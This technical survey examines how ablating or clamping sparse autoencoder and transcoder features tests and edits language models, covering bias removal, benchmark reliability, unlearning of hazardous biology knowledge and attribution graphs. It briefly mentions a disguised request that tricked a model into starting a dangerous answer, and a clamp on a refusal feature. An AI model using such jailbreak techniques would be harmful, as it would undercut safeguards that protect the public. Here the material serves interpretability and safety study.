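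A model can stop using a property for one purpose and still recognise it. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller ablated features in Gemma-2-9B, selected by their effect on the output. This reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without making the model less accurate at recognising names.

LEACE is designed to remove the gender information itself, but it could not have solved this task with the same training data. Let $Z$ be gender and $Y$ profession. Everyone in the training set has $Z = Y$, so $\Sigma_{XZ} = \Sigma_{XY}$, and an edit with $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ also has $P\Sigma_{XY} = 0$. No linear classifier could then predict profession better than a constant guess. SPLINCE also protects the task label, so it would have to both remove and preserve the same covariance.

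Label-based erasure needs some examples of male nurses or female professors, and with enough of them one could train the oracle instead. When the data include such examples, LEACE can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On all 28 professions, Holstege and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy only from 81.31% to 81.07%, but the gap between men and women also fell only modestly, from 14.20 to 12.12 points. None of these experiments tests LEACE and feature ablation on the same task, so the scores don't show which method is better.

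### Deleting the gendered words instead

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to validate the method. Of the 55 ablated features, 10 belong to the SAE on Pythia's embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Ablating only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

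An even simpler method deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trains a new classifier on the biased data. With activations from layer 1, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues used, it reached only 86.5% accuracy.

Ablating a feature for "she" at the embedding is close to removing the word from the text. SHIFT may have worked here because gender has obvious markers, and it could fail for a property the model has to infer. The 84% from later features is some evidence against this, although a feature in a later layer can still respond mainly to a particular word. An advantage of SHIFT over deleting words is that a person inspecting the features may notice a correlation nobody had suspected.

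### Turning SHIFT into a score for SAEs

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used the same procedure to compare SAEs. If an SAE separates gender from profession, ablating a few of its features should remove one and spare the other. They automated the choice of features by scoring each feature $a$ for a concept $c$:

$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}).$$

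Here $d_a$ is the feature's direction, $P$ is the weight vector of a linear probe, and the two averages are the feature's mean amounts on texts with and without the concept. The probe takes the SAE's output as its input, so zeroing the feature lowers the probe's score by exactly $d_a \cdot P$ times the feature's amount. If $d_a \cdot P = 0.5$ and the mean amounts are 4 for women and 1 for men, the feature's score is $0.5 \times (4 - 1) = 1.5$. If the mean amounts are equal, the feature's score is zero.

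In the automated SHIFT, $P$ comes from the biased classifier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human judge. Claude receives five texts that activate a feature and the words the feature promotes, and rates how closely the feature relates to each concept. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

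A faster version omits the judge and selects the highest-scoring features for a probe trained on gender. Scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. But the faster version needs gender labels, so it loses the main advantage of the original method.

The measure, now usually called spurious correlation removal (SCR), is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

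The original SHIFT result for Pythia, before retraining, would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$.

SAEs with newer activation rules, TopK and JumpReLU, scored higher than standard SAEs. In Pythia, ablating features from a single TopK SAE at the layer the classifier reads raised profession accuracy to 90%, slightly higher than with standard SAEs throughout the model. In Gemma, the classifiers relied mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession instead and found that gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% for professors and nurses. Classifiers relied more on gender with some language models and more on profession with others, and the strength of this reliance depended on training details such as the batch size.

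### Damage to one class and not the others

SCR needs two correlated labels. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which Karvonen and colleagues introduced alongside it, works with any set of $m$ classes, such as professions. They train one probe per class, ablate the features that matter most to class $i$, and measure every probe again. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of probe $j$ before the ablation and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy afterwards. In the form that *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes, the score is the average drop for the targeted probes minus the average drop for the others:

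$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (A_i - A_{i,i}) - \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If ablating the nurse features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy from 95% to 60% and the other probes' accuracy from 95% to 90%, the nurse class contributes $0.35 - 0.05 = 0.30$ to the score.

The two terms resemble intervention completeness and selectivity, but nobody retrains the probes after the ablation, so a new probe might still decode the property, as can happen after a single round of INLP. The probes also take the edited activation directly as input, so neither TPP nor SCR tests whether the rest of the model can process it.

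A high TPP score doesn't require meaningful features either. Without the language-model judge, an untrained SAE with random weights scored relatively well on Gemma. About 9,000 of its features were active at once, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With so many directions available, selecting by label can find some that affect one class more than the others.

### SAEBench and an audit of its scores

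In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to more than 200 SAEs, ablating between 5 and 500 features at a time. They preferred zero ablation to steering because steering a few features can change behaviour even when many others also represent the concept. Zero ablation removes the concept's influence only if the experimenter has found all the features that represent it.

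Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features in nested dictionaries, did best on both measures in Gemma-2-2B. For most other kinds, SCR scores got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits a general feature into many specific ones, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. Ablating more features did not eliminate the pattern. Someone using SHIFT with a large SAE may therefore have to find many narrow gender features, and could easily miss some.

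Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with both measures. With 500 features ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell as training progressed, which would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. TPP was also noisy. Repeated runs on one fixed SAE, with 50 features ablated, had a mean score of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021.

Chanin then tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. One SAE was perfect by construction, since it contained 4,096 of the true directions and gave the exact amount of each. With 10 features ablated, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one. Across the trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and recovery of the true directions was 0.65 with 10 features ablated and −0.64 with 500. The correlation for TPP with 10 features was −0.03.

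Chanin recommends avoiding both scores. His result also weakens the conclusions one can draw from SHIFT, because it shows that ablating features can remove an unwanted signal very well even when the features don't match the directions that make up the activation.

### Suppressing a feature only partly

Setting a feature to zero also removes whatever it contributes to other concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, proposed reducing a feature according to how strongly its current amount $x$ points to the target concept $c$. Their method, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), estimates how common each amount is under every concept and computes

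$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_k p(x \mid c_k)}, \qquad \tilde{x} = (1 - \pi_c(x))\,x.$$

Suppose a feature has an amount of 4, with a density of 0.3 for nouns and densities that add up to 0.1 for all other parts of speech. Then $\pi = 0.75$, and APP reduces the amount to 1. APP doesn't change amounts more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean, because the estimates there are unreliable.

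Fereidouni and colleagues compared APP with full zeroing and with AURA, an earlier method that scales each unit down by a fixed factor. They applied all three to neurons and to SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. In the table below, the gap is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. The other columns give the rise in perplexity.

| Units | Method | Part of speech: gap | Perplexity rise | News topic: gap | Perplexity rise |
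|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Zeroing | 0.115 | 22.87 | 0.096 | 16.91 |
| Neurons | APP | 0.224 | 0.57 | 0.347 | 0.39 |
| Features | Zeroing | 0 | 1.71 | 0.602 | 4.76 |
| Features | AURA | 0.406 | 0.36 | 0.577 | 0.59 |
| Features | APP | 0.302 | 0.34 | 0.601 | 0.23 |

On news topics, zeroing features appears as selective as APP, but it raised perplexity about 20 times as much as APP did. It also lowered the model's confidence almost equally for the target topic and the other topics. The drops differed by only 0.006, compared with 0.442 for APP. Across all five datasets and both measures, APP was more selective when applied to features than to neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while the same was true of zeroing in only 19.

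Some of the harm from zeroing probably comes from how Fereidouni and colleagues chose the features. They picked those with high average activity on the target concept, even if they were just as active on other concepts. In one SAE, about 18% of the most active features were the same for all four parts of speech, and zeroing those would damage every class. SHIFT's human judge and the attribution score of Karvonen and colleagues are meant to exclude such features, so zeroing may do less harm in their experiments.

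Partial suppression is also better for controlling a model than for testing what it uses, because the model can still use the part of the feature that APP leaves in place.

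## Setting biology features to zero and to negative values

In the SHIFT experiments, setting a few dozen features to zero changed a classifier's answers. However, in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy found that setting a biology feature to zero did not change a model's answer, but setting it to a large negative value did. They were trying to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it.

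### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues tested Gemma-2b-it on the 1,273 four-option biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark used as a proxy for measuring dangerous knowledge. The model answered 44.0% correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the options. To measure side effects, they used 97 questions from unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and the rise in prediction loss on ordinary web text.

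Their case study used a feature from layer 9 of the 18-layer model, which responds to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP biology data but only 2.6 on web text. They picked one question on which the feature was active, mainly at the correct option, and clamped the feature wherever it was active.

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
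|---|---|
| 0 | None noticeable, with the correct option still above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | The correct option starts to lose probability to one wrong option |
| About −18 to −20 | The wrong option rises above 0.99 |

Accuracy on the unrelated questions did not drop at any value down to −30. The clamp made the model fail in 19 of the 24 orders of the options. For other features and questions, that count ranged from 2 to 24.

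Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. The evidence that zero ablation is ineffective is thin, since it comes from one feature and one question. Their experiments with many features started at −1, so they don't show what happens when ten or fifty biology features are set to zero together.

### Why zero ablation might do nothing

The null result has at least three possible explanations. The model may not use the feature to answer the question, the same information may reach the output by another route, or the intervention may have been too weak to produce a visible change.

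A feature can be active on a question without contributing to the answer, just as a probe can decode a property that the model ignores. The question may not require biology. Gemma-2b-it got 39 of the 172 selected questions right in all 24 orders when it was given only the options. The longest option is correct in 42% of the full set, so a model can score well by favoring long options, whatever the topic. If the model could answer the case-study question without biology, zeroing a biology feature should have no effect.

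The model may instead get the same information from other features or from the SAE error, which the clamp leaves in place. As in Pythia-70M, the model's performance depends on this error. Dropping it at one layer of gemma-2-2b-it raised the loss by 0.89. How easily a model makes up for a missing feature also seems to depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zeroed features that respond to a single word. This lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 layers tested, but with one family of SAEs the word's rank returned to within a factor of two of its original value 96–98% of the time.

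Zero ablation removes everything the feature contributes, so calling the intervention too weak can only mean that the contribution was too small to change the answer by itself. Suppose the log-odds of the correct option are 8, a probability of 0.9997. If zeroing the feature lowers them to 5, the probability is still 0.993, and a plot of probabilities would show almost no change. Keeping only questions that the model gets right in every order of the options favours such confident answers. But Farrell and colleagues report that the correct option's logit, the raw score behind its probability, also began to fall only at values between −10 and −15, so any hidden effect was probably small.

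Further ablations could separate these explanations. If several features carry the same information, zeroing all of them together should make the answer worse even if zeroing one does not. If the model never used any of them, zeroing them together should also have no effect. If a single feature makes a small contribution, the effect of zeroing it should be detectable in the log-odds, averaged over many questions.

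### What a negative value adds

Clamping a feature with activation $f$ and direction $v$ to a negative value $c$, which an SAE never outputs, changes the model's activation by

$$\tilde{x} - x = -f\,v + c\,v.$$

The first term is zero ablation. The second adds a vector that no feature activation could have produced, and its size doesn't depend on how active the feature was. In the case study, the first term alone had no effect, so the new answer depended on the second. At $c = -20$, the whole edit would be 2.8 times as large as zero ablation alone even if the feature was at its maximum activation of 10.88, and 11 times as large at an activation of 2.

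Clamping a feature to a negative value can change the model's answer even when the model doesn't use the feature. Suppose that a later unit computes $\max(0, -v \cdot x - 10)$ and that only this feature contributes along $v$. On natural inputs $v \cdot x$ is never negative, so the unit outputs zero. It still outputs zero when the feature is clamped to 0 or −5, but at −20 it outputs 10, which can change the answer. Grant and colleagues call this kind of edit pernicious.

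The model might also use the feature in the ordinary way, with a small effect that becomes decisive only when the feature is set to a large negative value. That would produce a similar curve, flat at first and then steep. The success of the negative clamp therefore doesn't show that the feature was necessary, which zero ablation also failed to show.

The change in answer also looks more like a substitution than a loss of knowledge. At −20, the model gave one wrong option a probability above 0.99, whereas we might expect a model that had only lost the fact to guess. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying information and exchanging it for something else, and say it is unclear which is easier or more desirable.

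To test whether the direction matters, they used the original biology features to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen features. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions made the unlearning much weaker and added more loss. In gemma-2b-it, they worked just as well as the original directions. The case study came from gemma-2b-it, so the SAE may have served there mostly to detect biology text, and any large enough push may have disrupted the answer.

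An earlier control seems to suggest the opposite, but its result may reflect when the biology features are active. Clamping them changed the answer to the case-study question with few side effects, whereas clamping randomly chosen features that were active on that question had either no effect or large side effects. Biology features are rarely active outside biology, so clamping one would spare other subjects almost regardless of which vector the clamp added.

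### Many features compared with fine-tuning

For gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues chose features that were rare in Wikipedia text and common in the hazardous biology text. At layer 3, they clamped 10, 20 or 50 of these features to values from −1 to −100 and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces activations in a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

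Clamping and RMU could lower biology accuracy by similar amounts. Clamping lowered accuracy more on the 300 unrelated questions used for this model, but it seemed to add less loss on web text. Clamping ten features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50. Farrell and colleagues judge the side effects of clamping to be similar to or larger than those of RMU, and think that either SAEs or the interventions on them would have to improve a lot. RMU also showed signs of disrupting the model, with gemma-2b-it choosing option A on 62% of the questions afterward, up from 25%.

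Karvonen and colleagues later used negative clamping in one of the eight measures in SAEBench. An SAE scores well if clamping its features lowers the model's accuracy on hazardous biology without much reducing its accuracy on other subjects. If detecting the topic and then adding a large random vector to the activations can produce the same result, a high score is weak evidence that the SAE's features represent the knowledge.

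### Clamping only above a threshold

The original experiment's clamp was already conditional, since it acted only where a feature's activation was above zero. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, raised that threshold slightly because they found most features were active somewhere in the data and suspected many of these activations were false positives. They tested two clamps at layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, the version of the model without chat training.

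"Clamp Prime" sets each of five biology features to −300 when it is active above the threshold. "Refusal Clamp" uses ten biology features only as triggers. When any of them is active, it sets a different feature to −500. An automatic labeller had associated that feature with refusing requests. The general score in the table comes from a few subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

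| Method | Hazardous biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.60% | 57.10% |
| RMU | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.85% | 55.17% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.18% | 53.52% |

Both clamps lowered biology accuracy slightly more than RMU did, but they also lowered accuracy on the general subjects by 2 to 4 points, while RMU did not. Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two effects into one score from 0 to 1, which was 0.82 for Refusal Clamp, 0.81 for RMU and 0.80 for Clamp Prime. These are the best results from a search over settings, so such small differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

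Refusal Clamp had the largest effect on biology, even though it clamped no biology features. It sets a refusal feature to a large negative value, which should, if anything, make the model less likely to refuse. The clamped model produced gibberish when adversarial text was added to some of the biology questions. The clamp seems to disrupt the model whenever biology comes up, which lowers the score without removing any particular knowledge.

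### Training features towards zero

Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, avoided negative values by fine-tuning the model until the chosen features were less active on hazardous text. The lowest activation this training can reach is zero. Two further training terms keep the model's activations on harmless text, and on a small set of fluent sentences about the topic, close to the original. For Gemma-2-2B, the accuracies were:

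| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% |
| RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% |
| CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% |

CRISP came within two points of RMU on the hazardous questions and did far less damage to harmless biology. In Llama-3.1-8B it beat RMU on all three. This is good evidence that CRISP works as an unlearning method, but it is poor evidence about what the original model used, because CRISP changes the model's weights. Training can quiet a feature in many ways, including some that also alter the information in other features, and the training penalty covers the average activation of all features as well as the chosen ones. The result is therefore weak support for the claim that pushing features to zero works if enough of them are included at enough layers, and for the related idea that other features had made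 up for the missing one.

In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Seo and Kim (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by repeatedly filling in blanks, to shrink its activations along 64 SAE directions at each of three layers. Like INLP, this acts on everything along those directions. Accuracy on the hazardous cybersecurity questions in WMDP fell from 43.03% to 26.82%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.61% to 60.34%. Such training needs a random control, so they also tested 64 randomly chosen SAE directions, which gave scores of 30.23% and 61.69%. About four fifths of the drop in cybersecurity accuracy therefore occurred without any feature selection.

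At this strength, the model also failed to answer 91% of cybersecurity prompts that required a written reply, so its low multiple-choice score came with a general failure to produce text. At a weaker setting, the selected directions lowered accuracy to 41.17% and random vectors lowered it to 41.10%, averaged over three training runs.

### Removing a narrower target

An ordinary SAE may have no suitable feature for a narrow target. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, tried to make models forget individual fictitious authors. SAE training favors features that explain more variance. The three main directions of background text carried 329 times as much variance as the three main directions left in the texts to be forgotten after the background directions were removed. Their method, SCALPEL, trains an SAE to give similar features to different wordings of facts about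 the same author, and different features to background text.

SCALPEL then subtracts each chosen feature's contribution, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, and keeps the SAE error. A feature with activation $f$ ends up at $(1 - \alpha)f$, so $\alpha = 1$ is zero ablation and a larger $\alpha$ makes the feature negative. The search for the best strength began with 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which did not include zero ablation, although a later refinement could try values near 1.

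Zehavi and colleagues scored each method by how much more probability the model gave to correct answers about other authors than to correct answers about the authors it was meant to forget. During tuning, a standard SAE scored 0.073 in Qwen, 0.088 in Llama and 0.313 in Gemma, while SCALPEL and RMU each scored between 0.51 and 0.54 in all three models. An ablation can therefore fail because the SAE's dictionary did not isolate the target. They also state that SCALPEL filters the model's activations without erasing the knowledge from its weights.

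*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear detector on SAE features and replaced the model's reply with "I don't know" whenever the detector flagged the forbidden topic. This produced the lowest score on a WMDP test without editing any features. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from about 32% to 0% in both models tested, while MMLU fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points. The 0% score is well below what guessing would give because the method replaced the model's answers and left its knowledge unchanged.

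Li and colleagues traced several false alarms on harmless questions to features for style. One of these features responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the replies used to train the detector. Farrell and colleagues, Khoriaty and colleagues and CRISP all chose features by similarly comparing hazardous and harmless text, so some of their "biology" features could also reflect how the hazardous texts were written.

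## Clamping features to test attribution graphs

Clamping features changed a small model's answers about biology, and it is also the main test of circuits in much larger models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to draw a graph of the steps that lead a model to one output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the researchers check it by clamping features in the original.

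### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE splits up a single activation and leaves open how the model computes one activation from another. A transcoder also uses a large dictionary of sparse features, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

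$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%.

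Replacing all the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence.

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They add the transcoder's errors back as constants and freeze the normalisation factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but the constants make up any difference between the two, so the match isn't evidence that they work in the same way. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

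### What the graph contains

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two. With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The edges into a feature therefore sum to its value before that threshold.

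Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then group features by hand into "supernodes". For example, when the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers group them together because only the word's first letter matters here.

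A feature can also influence another through intermediate ones. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one, and add up paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

### Clamping a group over several layers

Because a cross-layer feature contributes to many layers, an experimenter has to decide where to change it. Ameisen and colleagues use a procedure called constrained patching:

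1. Run the prompt normally and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a group of features, a multiplier $M$ and a range of layers. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the features, and −1 sets each to the negative of its value.
3. At every layer in the range, add $(M - 1)\,a_s$ times the feature's output vector for that layer to the recorded MLP output.
4. Hold those outputs fixed, run the model onwards from the last layer of the range, and compare the changes in later features and in the output with the graph.

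Adding the feature's vectors during a normal run could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may alter layer 3, and the feature's vector for layer 3 may already include that alteration. Fixing the outputs prevents the double counting, but it also blocks any indirect effects of the edit within the range.

Multiplying a source feature's activation $a_s$ by $M$ directly changes a target's input by $(M - 1)\,a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight from source to target. Ablation ($M = 0$) removes the source's contribution, and a multiplier of −1 removes twice that amount. The experiment nearly always confirms direct edges, because the same weights produce both the prediction and the result. If the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then only the effects on C and the word test the graph when A is clamped. Lindsey and colleagues likewise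 treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the graph, one pathway computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which works like an entry in an addition table and promotes sums ending in 5. Another pathway estimates the sum at roughly 92. The two pathways combine to give 95.

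If the graph is right, suppressing the last-digit features should not change the estimate of size, and suppressing the size features should not change the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by clamping each group of features at −1 times its value.

| Group clamped at −1 | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | Last-digit pathway suppressed, size pathway mostly intact, answer 98 |
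| Second number ends in 9 | Last-digit pathway suppressed, size pathway mostly intact, answer 91 |
| Rough size of either number | Size pathway suppressed, last-digit pathway intact |
| "_6 + _9" | Probability spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Probability spreads over a wider range |

This is good evidence for two separate pathways, since general damage would be unlikely to leave a different one intact each time. The graph predicts the new answers less well. An answer of 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9, but by the same reasoning the second clamp should have produced 92, and the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

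In a related test, the substituted feature did predict the new digit. Lindsey and colleagues found the "_6 + _9" feature active in a citation where the model had to give the year of a journal's volume 36. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and adding 36 gives the correct year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does.

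A multiplier of −1 is not always enough. In the "DAG" example, applying it to the group that promotes an A in second place had only a minor effect on the answer. That group contains one feature, while the group for D contains six. Changing the multiplier to −5 produced a larger effect.

### How well the graphs predict

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present only successes. However, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any clamp.

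Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in the graph, each over its own layer and the next two, and recorded how much later features changed. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. This is better evidence than the case studies that the connections matter at ordinary values, because the test ablated features instead of pushing them to negative values. But it compares only the sizes of the changes, so a feature that rises when the graph predicts a fall can still count as agreement. Some of the agreement may also come from direct effects that the procedure guarantees.

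Influence through all paths predicted the effect of an ablation on the output better than direct edges did. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that direct contributions can predict the effect of an intervention very poorly. He studied two reward models, which score a language model's replies, and compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of replacing that component's activation. The average rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027, though each rests on only three pairs of replies. In one pair, the last MLP made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 units, but replacing the first MLP, which can act through all the components after it, had the largest effect, 30.31 units.

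In another test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in activations. The cosine similarity between these changes was about 0.8 one layer later and fell over further layers, while their sizes diverged even more. Long chains of features are therefore the least certain part of a graph, although many of the published explanations depend on them.

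The case studies are also a lenient test of the graphs. The researchers usually clamp several features at once and check only the direction of the effect. They typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which biases the test in the graph's favour. A fair control would run the same search over layer ranges for randomly chosen groups of equally active features.

Freezing attention can reverse a result. In one example, a disguised request tricked Haiku into starting a dangerous answer, which it then broke off with a sentence beginning "However". Lindsey and colleagues set features for the start of a new sentence to zero. The model mostly refused directly when they froze attention, but kept complying when they let attention respond to the edit.

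### Why the multipliers are so large

Ameisen and colleagues often had to clamp features to negative multiples to change an answer, and they describe their choice of strengths as ad hoc. When they add a feature that was inactive on the prompt, they often use values well above its typical activation. Lindsey and colleagues took features for synonyms from one prompt and inserted them into prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model switched to a synonym in all three languages, but only when the features were set to about four times their original activation, and the reported result uses six times. Grant and colleagues note that some of these experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

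A large multiplier could compensate for features that the experimenter missed. Suppose the chosen group provides a share $p$ of a signal and other features or errors provide the rest. Clamping the group at $M$ leaves

$$pM + (1 - p)$$

of the signal, which is zero when $M = -(1 - p)/p$. A group with half the signal needs a multiplier of −1, and one with a sixth needs −5. If all the contributions lie along the same direction, the total stays within its natural range even though the clamped features don't. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. One could test this by adding related features to the group, which should bring the required multiplier closer to zero.

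The other possibility, as with the negative biology clamps, is that the edit activates something the model doesn't use on natural inputs. If a clamp at −5 changes the answer, a path must lead from that direction to the output. But the model may not use that path to produce the behaviour at the feature values it generates itself, which are the ones most circuit claims are about.

### How common divergence is

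Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions move activations from the natural distribution:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- **SAE reconstruction** replaces an activation with the SAE's version of it. They used 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns new coordinates in which a few numbers encode one variable, then copies those numbers from one input's activation into another's. They used 1,000 edited activations from a 7-billion-parameter model.

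Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the edited activations to turn them into the natural ones. For two sets of $N$ activations, it is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|h_i - \hat{h}_{\pi(i)}\|,$$

where $\pi$ pairs each natural activation with an edited one. All three methods produced larger distances than a comparison of natural activations with each other. Grant and colleagues also extend their disc proof, in which combining coordinates from two natural activations gives an unnatural one, to every convex region except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

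They didn't measure this distance for clamped transcoder features, and they clamped nothing in the SAE test. So the divergence at a multiplier of 15 is an inference, though a very plausible one. They also stress that divergence alone doesn't invalidate a method.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether divergence undermines a test depends on how later layers respond to it and on the claim being tested. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a coordinate $b$, which is 1 on short sentences and 3 on long ones. Copying $b$ from a short sentence into a long one creates a combination of activations that no sentence produces. The sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change, and the divergence doesn't undermine the claim that the model uses the sign of $b$.

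For the pernicious case, Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}
$$

The network outputs class A if $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive. Each class has two natural activations, and the average for A minus the average for B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to the B activations should make the network output A.

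| Activation | $h$ | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

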